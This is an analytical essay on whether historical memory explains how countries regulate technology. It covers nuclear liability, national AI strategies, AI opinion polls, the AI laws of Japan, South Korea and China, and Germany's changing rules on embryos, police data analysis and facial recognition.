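Jasanoff and Kim inferred these pictures from speeches, laws, court rulings, official reports and newspapers. In 1947, for example, the newspaper *Donga-ilbo* ran a series of columns on the scientific reconstruction of the fatherland. In 1972 the military ruler Park Chung Hee added a constitutional article on developing science and technology for the national economy. They also compared how the two countries responded to shocks such as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, because officials who draw different conclusions from the same accident probably started with different ideas about the technology.

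Compensation for accidents is an example. In 1975 South Korea limited liability for a nuclear accident to 3 billion won, then worth 6.2 million dollars. By 2001 it had raised the limit to 50 billion won, still far below the American total of 10 billion dollars. Poverty could explain the 1975 limit, but South Korea was much richer by 2001, so the remaining gap suggests that its officials were less concerned than American officials about a catastrophe, or more concerned about protecting the industry.

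This method describes national attitudes well, but it cannot prove that they caused the policies. Jasanoff and Kim identified the South Korean attitude partly from South Korean policy, so the two were bound to match. The earlier research plan by Jasanoff and colleagues listed memory and history among the themes to study in each country, and researchers who look for a theme in a nation's documents will usually find it. The plan included Germany as a third case, but the published article covers only two countries, which differ in wealth, political system and much else that could explain their policies.

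Politics and economics offer a rival explanation. A study by Sovacool, an energy policy scholar, identified six conditions that supported nuclear power in both Japan and South Korea:

- a state that guided economic development;
- centralised energy planning;
- campaigns that linked technology with national revival;
- the influence of technical experts on policy;
- the suppression of challenges to political authority;
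- little civic activism.

Japan fits poorly with the idea that countries' fears follow their histories, because it built a large nuclear industry after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The contested politics of the Asian atom* (Park and Sovacool, 2023) describes Japan's and South Korea's commitment to nuclear power as unwavering even after the Fukushima accident of 2011. That slightly overstates it, since Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and a South Korean president announced a phase-out in 2017. But both countries still use nuclear power, whereas Germany, which had suffered neither a nuclear attack nor a major reactor accident, decided within months of Fukushima to give it up.

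### Four governments, one story about AI

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) applies Jasanoff and Kim's concept to AI. It groups the recurring themes in strategy documents and speeches from China, the United States, France and Germany, published between 2017 and 2021, and finds that the four governments told a "strikingly similar" story.

In this story, AI is an unstoppable revolution. Rival countries are investing heavily, so a nation's prosperity and security depend on keeping up. Nobody knows how it will turn out, so the country needs strong leadership. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the call for leadership conflicts with the claim that AI is unstoppable, because leaders have little to decide if its course is already fixed.

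The governments wanted different things from AI. Germany concentrated on manufacturing and promised to protect citizens' self-determination. France wanted better medicine and cleaner transport. Its president, Emmanuel Macron, cited Descartes and warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a form of control. The Trump administration promised to help American workers by removing barriers to business. Chinese planners wanted systems that could detect changes in group psychology early, to help keep society stable.

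The German AI strategy's references to the constitution may reflect the memory of dictatorship. Most of the other history that Bareis and Katzenbach quote is about success. An American official recalled that the country's oil had fuelled the world's industries and its medicine had conquered diseases. Chinese planners presented AI as the successor to earlier industrial revolutions. Even when Macron warned about surveillance, he alluded to a novelist rather than to the German occupation.

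Governments write AI strategies largely to attract investment and talent, so these documents may understate officials' fears. Bareis and Katzenbach attribute the national differences to culture, politics and economics, without trying to separate their effects. The differences often have simple explanations, such as Germany's large manufacturing industry or the Chinese ruling party's interest in social stability.

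### Disagreement inside each country

A national strategy can also hide disagreement within a country. Interviews with 40 experts in Germany, the United States and China found three competing visions of AI in each country. In Germany, officials and campaign groups hoped that good regulation would give Europe an independent position in the AI market. Companies and trade unions emphasized international cooperation more and wanted separate rules for different uses of AI. Academics described AI as a tool that people must control.

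American academics and campaigners said much the same about tools and human responsibility, while large American companies wanted a leading role in regulating themselves. An American professor might therefore agree more with a German professor than with a Silicon Valley executive. The Chinese experts expressed national pride in AI but complained about the shortage of advanced chips and about investors who chase quick profits. People in all three countries feared falling behind the others. The interviews probably understate disagreement in China, because they included no Chinese journalists or campaigners.

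Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared fears by camp instead of by country. They analysed one text from each of three sources:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will wipe out humanity;
- the investor Marc Andreessen, who fears stagnation and excessive regulation;
- the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned about harm to marginalised communities.

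All three manifestos come from the United States, so people who share a national history can have opposite fears about AI. Three manifestos cannot show how many people hold each view.

### What people say in polls

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of public opinion. It reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in the first half of 2025. Respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer.

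| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 |
| Median of 25 countries | 34 | 42 | 16 |

The share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was larger in 18 of the other 24 countries surveyed than in Germany, so Germans are not unusually fearful. They gave almost the same answers as the Japanese, and both countries stand out for their large share of people with mixed feelings. Israelis were less worried than Germans, as they are about genetics, but South Koreans were even less worried.

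The survey covered nine EU members, which allows a rough test of whether the memory of dictatorship makes people more anxious about AI. Greece, Spain, Poland, Hungary and the eastern part of Germany were all under dictatorship at some point after 1945. In these five countries, an average of 37 per cent of people were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 37.5 per cent in Italy, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, which have not had a dictatorship since 1945. A history of dictatorship therefore does not seem to lead to a general fear of AI, although the survey question was about daily life rather than the state and could have missed a specific fear of government surveillance.

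Trust in regulators doesn't follow such a history either. Among the EU members surveyed, Germans and the Dutch were the most likely to trust the EU to regulate AI effectively, while Poles were among the least likely. 72 per cent of Israelis trusted their own country to do it, compared with 44 per cent of Americans.

Concern about AI can differ more within a country than between countries. According to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, 59 per cent of older Greeks were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18 per cent of younger Greeks. This 41-point gap is wider than the one between the United States and South Korea. Older people were also more worried in most of the other countries, including some that have never had a dictatorship, so memories of Greece's military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974 may not explain why older Greeks were more concerned.

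The wording of a question affects the result. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, whereas the polling company Ipsos (2026) measured nervousness and excitement separately in 32 countries. People under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52 per cent) and also the most likely to be excited (56 per cent). This can be consistent with Pew's finding about age, because young people who feel both strongly may tell Pew they are equally concerned and excited.

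Two surveys published in September 2026, each covering 37 countries, give different impressions of public opinion on AI. Gallup found that optimism outweighed concern, although worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of the countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew found widespread pessimism about AI's effects on jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People may well enjoy using AI and still expect it to put others out of work.

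*More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. Income may therefore predict this fear better than national history does. It is a poor predictor of worry about AI in general, since Germany, Japan, Israel and South Korea are all rich and were below the median for concern in 2025.

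Pew's 2025 survey did not include China, but in a 2022 Ipsos survey, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that the Chinese share had risen by 9 percentage points by 2025. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. The German share rose by 12 points over the same three years, a large change for an attitude said to be rooted in events before 1990.

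### AI law in Japan, South Korea and China

Historical explanations are available for the AI laws of all three countries, but each has a simpler rival.

| Country | Main rules | Historical explanation | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025, with no penalties | Defeat in 1945 taught Japan to rebuild through technology | Japan lags behind in AI and has a shrinking workforce |
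| South Korea | General AI law in force since January 2026, with small fines | Technology lifted the country out of poverty | Large technology industry; European example; deepfake scandals |
| China | Separate binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots | Foreign powers humiliated a technologically weak China | The ruling party wants to control information and compete with America |

Japan's parliament passed its AI law in May 2025. The law set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national plan for AI. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no penalty if they do not. The government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights, and it can offer guidance.

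One historical explanation is that after 1945 many Japanese leaders blamed the defeat partly on inferior science and wanted to rebuild the country through technology. The campaigns for national revival in Sovacool's study fit this account. But the government gave more immediate reasons for the bill, saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens felt uneasy about it. The memory of defeat was also compatible with a stricter law, since a team within the governing Liberal Democratic Party had proposed binding duties for developers of the most powerful models in early 2024. The war could even support a prediction of stricter regulation, because wartime Japan had a political police force that arrested people for their ideas.

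South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and must label its output. When AI affects areas like health care, hiring or loans, they must also meet further requirements, such as human oversight. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

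The memory of rapid development fits the law's support for research, data centres and start-ups better than it fits the duties on companies. Legislators could take the idea of stricter rules for riskier uses from the EU, and public anger in 2024 over sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls gave them a recent reason to require labels.

South Koreans also remember military rule, which ended in 1987. President Yoon Suk Yeol revived that memory on 3 December 2024 by declaring martial law, which parliament overturned within hours. Parliament passed the AI law 23 days later. The law exempts systems used only for defence or national security, and it doesn't ban facial recognition by the police. A committee had already agreed on the text in November, so this is not a strong test, but it shows that a vivid memory of state abuse need not lead legislators to restrict the state's use of AI.

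China has no general AI law. Since 2022 its regulators have issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. Chatbots open to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that could undermine state power. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

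Chinese leaders often speak of a "century of humiliation", from the First Opium War of 1839 to the communist victory of 1949, and conclude that a technologically backward country invites attack. That lesson fits the government's 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. However, the United States also wants to lead in AI and has no such memory. American limits on chip exports, imposed after the plan, now give China another reason to develop its own technology. Humiliation by foreigners is a much weaker explanation for China's censorship of chatbots. The Communist Party already controlled newspapers and websites, and its AI rules extend that control to a new medium.

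A government can also decide which memories institutions keep alive. In China, schools and museums teach the century of humiliation, but the Communist Party restricts discussion of the Cultural Revolution, when people denounced their neighbours and colleagues. Memories of the Cultural Revolution could support a case for limiting surveillance, but hardly any Chinese institution is free to make it.

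### Choosing a memory to fit the law

Most countries have enough history to explain almost any policy. Japan passed a permissive AI law, and commentators can cite its reconstruction after defeat as the reason. If the law had been strict, they could have cited Hiroshima or the wartime police instead.

An analyst who chooses a historical memory after reading a country's AI law can easily find one that seems to explain it, even if memory had no influence. Suppose a country has four well-known memories, and each is equally likely to favour strict or permissive rules, independently of the others. Whatever law the country passes, the chance that at least one memory fits it is 1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16, or about 94 per cent. The psychologist Norbert Kerr described a version of this problem in 1998 and called it HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known".

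An analyst who states her prediction first loses this freedom. She has to name the remembered event, the lesson people drew from it, the rule she expects and the result that would count against her prediction. She also has to write down what the rival explanation predicts, because if both explanations predict the same law, the case can't be used to choose between them.

South Korea's next revision of its AI law could test whether historical memory shapes regulation. Researchers who think the memory of military rule matters could predict now that parliament will add limits on the police and intelligence services, while those who think industry matters more could predict lighter duties for companies and no new limits on the state. For laws that already exist, an analyst knows the outcome and may unconsciously choose a memory that fits. To reduce this bias, she could ask historians who have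 not read the AI laws which lessons each country drew from its past, and then compare their answers with the laws.

One correct prediction would still prove little, because a random guess between strict and permissive is right half the time. Random guesses would be right for all five of five countries only once in 32 times. But that holds only if the countries decide independently, and governments often copy one another's AI laws.

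## How long does a lesson from the past hold back a government?

Between 2002 and 2026, Germany loosened its embryo rules slowly and in small steps, but it abandoned its promised limits on facial recognition within a few years. Germany's history before 1990 did not change in that time, so something else must have, such as how people remembered that history or what they had to give up to act on it.

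### Importing stem cells

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 bans taking stem cells from embryos in the country. The Act did not cover imported cells, because scientists did not derive human embryonic stem cells until 1998. In 2000 the neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle applied for public money to work on imported cells, and parliament had to decide whether to allow it.

Germany's Stem Cell Act, passed in April 2002, generally prohibits importing embryonic stem cells but allows exceptions. DRZE's *Legal regulation of stem cell research in Germany* lists the conditions. Scientists abroad must have derived the cells legally before 1 January 2002, from embryos created for a pregnancy but no longer needed. Nobody may have paid for the embryos. The research must have important aims, and researchers must first have tried animal cells as far as possible. A federal health institute checks each application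 with the advice of an ethics commission.

Critics called the law hypocritical, since it let German scientists benefit from something that would have been a crime in Germany. In *Benefiting from Past Wrongdoing, Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines*, Takala and Häyry thought the law was quite possibly just a political compromise between the dignity of embryos and the freedom of research, but they also tried to construct the best moral defence of it.

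Their defence relies mainly on incentives. Cells derived before 2002 came from embryos that were already dead, and no German decision could change that. If Germany refuses all newer cells, no foreign laboratory can profit by destroying another embryo for German customers. However, a German laboratory that buys old cells may help fund a supplier that still destroys embryos.

The other part of the defence is that using cells illegally derived in Germany would resemble using the results of Nazi experiments, while other countries do not have that history. This is a weak argument for treating foreign cells differently, because if an embryo has human dignity, destroying it is as wrong in Israel as in Germany. On this reading, the historical lesson does more to spare Germany from guilt than to protect embryos.

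Germany allows researchers to import embryonic stem cell lines only if the lines were created before a cut-off date. Takala and Häyry warned in 2007 that legislators could never move this date without encouraging the destruction of embryos abroad. Scientists, however, had complained that the older cell lines were few and contaminated with animal material. In April 2008 parliament voted 346 to 228 to move the date to 1 May 2007.

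The change did not cause the destruction of any embryo already used by 2007. But the defence depends on what laboratories expect, and after one change they could reasonably expect another. That expectation was probably too weak to matter much, because German researchers were a small part of the world market. According to Biopolitical Times, the new date was also still in force in early 2024, when the newest cells Germans could import were almost 17 years old.

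Keeping the rule hindered German scientists. DRZE notes that few of them could use EU funding for stem cell work. But the rule did less harm than scientists had feared in 2002. From 2007 they could turn adult human cells into cells much like embryonic ones, and Biopolitical Times reports that no treatment based on embryonic stem cells had become routine by 2024. The survival of the 2007 date is therefore only modest evidence of commitment. A better test would be whether the rule survived once German patients needed an effective therapy made from forbidden cells. Takala and Häyry expected legislators to avoid the subject until the benefits were too great to ignore, and then to allow the therapy.

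### Testing embryos and fetuses

Most German lawyers and doctors assumed that the 1990 Act also banned preimplantation genetic diagnosis. A Berlin doctor who had tested embryos for three couples reported himself to the authorities, and in July 2010 Germany's highest criminal court acquitted him. The judges relied partly on the Act's exception for choosing sperm to avoid a severe sex-linked disease. They reasoned that a parliament that allowed this could hardly have meant to punish a test for similarly severe conditions.

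Parliament then had to write its own rule. In July 2011 it voted by 326 to 260 for the present general ban, which allows narrow exceptions with ethics approval in each case. Chancellor Angela Merkel had wanted a complete ban. Legislators faced little pressure here from security concerns or industry. Supporters of testing had a strong consistency argument, because the same couples could already have a fetus tested and then end the pregnancy.

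German abortion law changed more in wording than in practice when parliament abolished the separate exemption for fetal damage in 1995. Parliament wanted to avoid suggesting that disabled lives are worth less. *Non-invasive prenatal testing in Germany* quotes a scholar who considered the change an "ethical necessity for Germany" because of the Nazi past. But a doctor may still end a late pregnancy to prevent serious harm to the woman's mental health, and a diagnosis of fetal disability can be grounds for expecting such harm. Parliament therefore honoured the lesson of the Nazi past with little effect on women's access to late abortion.

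Germany's public insurance came to cover the prenatal blood test for Down's syndrome in a similar way. The committee that approved coverage treated the test as a medical product and considered the ethical questions outside its remit. The manufacturer argued that the test would prevent miscarriages by reducing the need for riskier procedures. Official guidelines specify that it is not a screening test, because Germans associate mass genetic screening with eugenics. Yet German obstetricians estimated in 2019 that up to 90 per cent of pregnant women might use it once insurance paid, which would make it mass screening in practice.

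### Embryo research and egg donation

The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats that governed from 2021 planned to go further. According to Biopolitical Times, the president of the Leopoldina told the research ministry's conference in October 2023 that the government wanted to let clinics fertilise more eggs than they would transfer and choose the embryo with the best prospects. This would reduce dangerous multiple pregnancies and produce many spare embryos, which supporters of embryo research hoped to use.

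At the same conference, the lawyer Jochen Taupitz put the number of surplus frozen embryos in Germany at about 50,000, which is surprisingly large under a law designed to prevent them. Scientists now have a practical argument they lacked in 1990, that these embryos will otherwise be thrown away. The 1988 cabinet report had rejected that argument.

In April 2024 a government-appointed commission concluded that parliament could legalise egg donation if it protected donors and children. The original ban rested mainly on the fear that a child would suffer from having one genetic and one birth mother, so lifting it would be weak evidence that the memory of Nazism had lost influence. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without lifting the bans on egg donation and embryo research.

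### Police data analysis

Police in Hesse have used software called hessenDATA since 2017. It is based on a product of the American company Palantir and searches separate police databases for links between people, vehicles and places. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that such analysis itself interferes with informational self-determination, because combining files can reveal things about a person that no single file contains. The police therefore need a precise law, and the more intrusive the analysis, the more serious the danger must be to justify it. The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own.

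The court's ruling changed how states write their laws, but it did not stop the technology from spreading. Hesse rewrote its law and kept the software. The University of Oxford's *Germany* (2026) reports that at least three states use versions of the Palantir product and that Baden-Württemberg plans to join them. Bavaria started using its version in September 2024, 19 months after the ruling, and uses it mostly in low-risk cases such as property crime, which is hard to reconcile with the court's emphasis on serious dangers.

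### From a promised ban to live recognition

The same coalition had promised in 2021 to rule out biometric recognition in public, and in November 2022 it asked the EU to ban live recognition. In August 2024 a man killed three people with a knife at a festival in Solingen. The government responded with a security package that would have let the police match suspects' faces with pictures from the internet. In October the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, blocked the face-matching provision, largely because states led by Christian Democrats thought it too weak.

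The promise therefore lasted less than three years. The same parties that made it abandoned it, so a change of government cannot explain the reversal.

The next coalition, of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, went further. taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reports that the coalition parties passed a law in July 2026 that lets the federal police use live facial recognition at railway stations in especially dangerous situations. The Bundestag had to repeat the vote because the law needed a majority of all members of parliament. According to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026), it passed on 25 September by 322 votes to 134, with 118 abstentions, and the Bundesrat also approved it. Supporters cited the search for an abducted child as an example. The police may also use AI to detect movements that suggest a crime, such as drawing a knife.

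The government also revived the plan for matching faces with internet pictures. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), a government bill, explains that investigators may currently compare such images only by hand, using ordinary search engines. The bill would let them use special software to make prosecution more effective. A companion bill names international terrorism as the main threat.

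Legal opinion is divided on the draft law amending Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure. Piechaczek (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, welcomed it on behalf of the German Association of Judges, but the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026), a civil rights group, called it largely unconstitutional. The bills were still before parliament when a committee heard experts on 21 September.

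### Searching a database that nobody may build

The AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet. Facial search needs such a database because the software reduces a photograph to measurements, such as the distances between eyes, nose and mouth, and compares them with measurements already taken from other faces. Köver (2026) reports in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that both the Bundestag's research service and an expert opinion for AlgorithmWatch concluded that the planned searches would be impossible without such a database.

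In reply, Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, agreed that the AI Act forbids the police from collecting the pictures themselves, but told the committee that they could use outside providers such as PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces. Another bill in the Bundestag expressly allows cooperation with third parties outside the EU.

Köver objects that these providers break the same ban. Link can argue from the ban's literal wording that an officer who searches an existing database neither creates nor expands it. But the European Parliament wanted the ban because face search engines can make people feel constantly watched, and people will feel no less watched if the police are the customer. Police fees could also pay for collecting more images.

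The Stem Cell Act similarly let Germans use the results of something they had banned at home, but its cut-off date limited the incentive to destroy more embryos. A cut-off date would make little sense for face searches, because the police want recent pictures. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore stronger for face searches than it was for stem cells.

The ban has had little effect on PimEyes so far. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) found that PimEyes still offered German customers up to 75 searches a day for €32.90 a month. The ban has applied since February 2025, but Germany did not name the Federal Network Agency to enforce it until summer 2026. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes, and it declined to say whether it was investigating. The government may therefore want the police to use a service that its own regulator is supposed to stop.

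### Private messages

Germany did resist a different EU surveillance plan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for images of child abuse. In October 2025 the German government refused to support a version of this. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, a Social Democrat, said that scanning without suspicion had no place under the rule of law, and the Christian Democrats' parliamentary leader, Jens Spahn, compared it to opening everybody's letters. The Council dropped the scanning obligation the following month.

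This is the best recent example of Germany keeping a limit under pressure, because few politicians want to seem lenient about child abuse. But memory may not have been the reason. The Weimar constitution of 1919 already protected the secrecy of letters, so Spahn's comparison doesn't depend on a lesson from the Nazis or the Stasi. Security experts and technology companies also opposed the plan, because weaker encryption would expose everyone to criminals.

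Germany resisted compulsory scanning of private messages, but its ministers have been less protective when companies scan voluntarily. An EU exemption allowing voluntary scanning lapsed in April 2026. heise online's *Dobrindt* reports that the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, called the European Parliament's refusal to extend it a "dramatic mistake".

| Subject | What gave way | What held |
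|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | Imports allowed in 2002; later cut-off date in 2008 | No derivation in Germany; cut-off date unchanged after 2008 |
| Embryo testing | Exceptions for severe conditions in 2011 | General ban and approval of each case |
| Prenatal blood test | Public funding from 2022 | No official screening programme |
| Police data analysis | Use spread to more states | Need for a precise law |
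| Live facial recognition | Federal police may use it under a law passed in 2026 | Limited to especially dangerous situations |
| Matching faces with internet pictures | Governments proposed it in 2024 and 2026 | Still before parliament in September 2026 |
| Private messages | Interior minister supports voluntary scanning | Refusal of compulsory scanning in 2025 |

### Is the generation that remembers dying out?

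A common explanation is that restraint fades as the people with direct memories die, but Germany loosened its limits on surveillance faster than its embryo rules, even though the Nazi period is more distant than the Stasi. Someone who was 18 in 1945 was 75 when parliament passed the Stem Cell Act and would have been 99 in 2026. Someone who was 18 when the Berlin Wall fell was only 55 in 2026, the age of many ministers. Only East Germans lived under the Stasi, though, so most German legislators never had direct memories of it.

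Germany's intelligence reform of November 2026 is a closer test. West Germany separated its police from its secret services after the war, at the Allies' insistence, because the Gestapo had combined their powers. Köver (2026) reports in *Die Woche, in der wir Richtung Geheimpolizei gehen* that the reform would let agents of the domestic intelligence service secretly enter homes and delete or manipulate data. She warns of "a kind of secret police" and is astonished that hardly anyone protested.

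The Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026) records 308 votes for the reform and 190 against. The far-right AfD cast 133 of the votes against, but the domestic intelligence service has monitored the party, so self-interest may explain its opposition. Among the Greens, who had called for the census boycott of 1987, 69 abstained and two voted against. Critics use the term "secret police" as a warning, so people still know what one is, but that knowledge no longer leads many of them to protest or decides how parties vote.

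### Does pressure outweigh memory?

Security pressure explains the timing of the surveillance laws much better. The government proposed face matching within weeks of the Solingen attack, and the next government cites terrorism in its bills. The lack of similar pressure also explains why the embryo rules changed less, since stem cell research never produced treatments that the ban would have denied to patients.

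But an attack alone was not enough to end Germany's restraint. After a terrorist killed 12 people at a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, the authorities tested facial recognition at Südkreuz station but did not introduce it. In January 2020 the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, removed it from a draft police law. By 2024 the technology had become cheap, and the police were embarrassed not to have it. A journalist using the face search engine PimEyes had taken about half an hour to find pictures of Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction terrorist group who had been in hiding for 30 years. After her arrest that February, police representatives asked why amateurs could use a tool that officers could not.

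Pressure also comes from people who already use a technology. According to the University of Oxford, the Federal Criminal Police Office has more than seven million images in its facial recognition system, and its investigators know what a larger collection could do. German embryologists have no comparable experience because the 1990 Act kept them from doing the research. Path dependence may therefore explain much of the difference between the two fields.

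Pressure does not explain every decision. Germany's parliament allowed embryo testing in 2011 without any threat to security or industry, and the country opposed compulsory message scanning even though the police wanted more evidence of child abuse. Analysts also need to measure pressure independently of the outcome, for example by counting attacks or lost research funds.

### Does only constitutional case law survive?

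The third explanation is that a lesson outlasts a change of government only if constitutional judges have made it binding. The 2021 promise fits this well. It appeared in a coalition agreement, which no court could enforce, and it did not outlast the government that wrote it. The 2023 judgment had more effect because Hesse had to change its law whatever its ministers wanted.

The ban on embryo research is the main exception to this explanation. It has stayed in force under every chancellor since Kohl, although the Constitutional Court has never decided the status of an embryo in a laboratory. Statute and habit seem to have been enough to sustain it. Politicians may expect the court to extend its 1975 ruling to such embryos, which would fit the explanation, but many legal scholars and members of the Ethics Council think parliament is free to allow the research.

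Court rulings can also come long after a government has acted. Police in Hesse had used their software for about six years before the court ruled on it. The government argues that earlier rulings on video surveillance and number-plate readers support its plans for searching the internet. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor, told the committee in September that those rulings do not apply, because an internet search affects more sensitive data. If parliament passes the bills, the court may eventually have to decide who is right. By then the police could have been searching for years, and if the government lost, it could do as Hesse did and rewrite the law to keep the technology.
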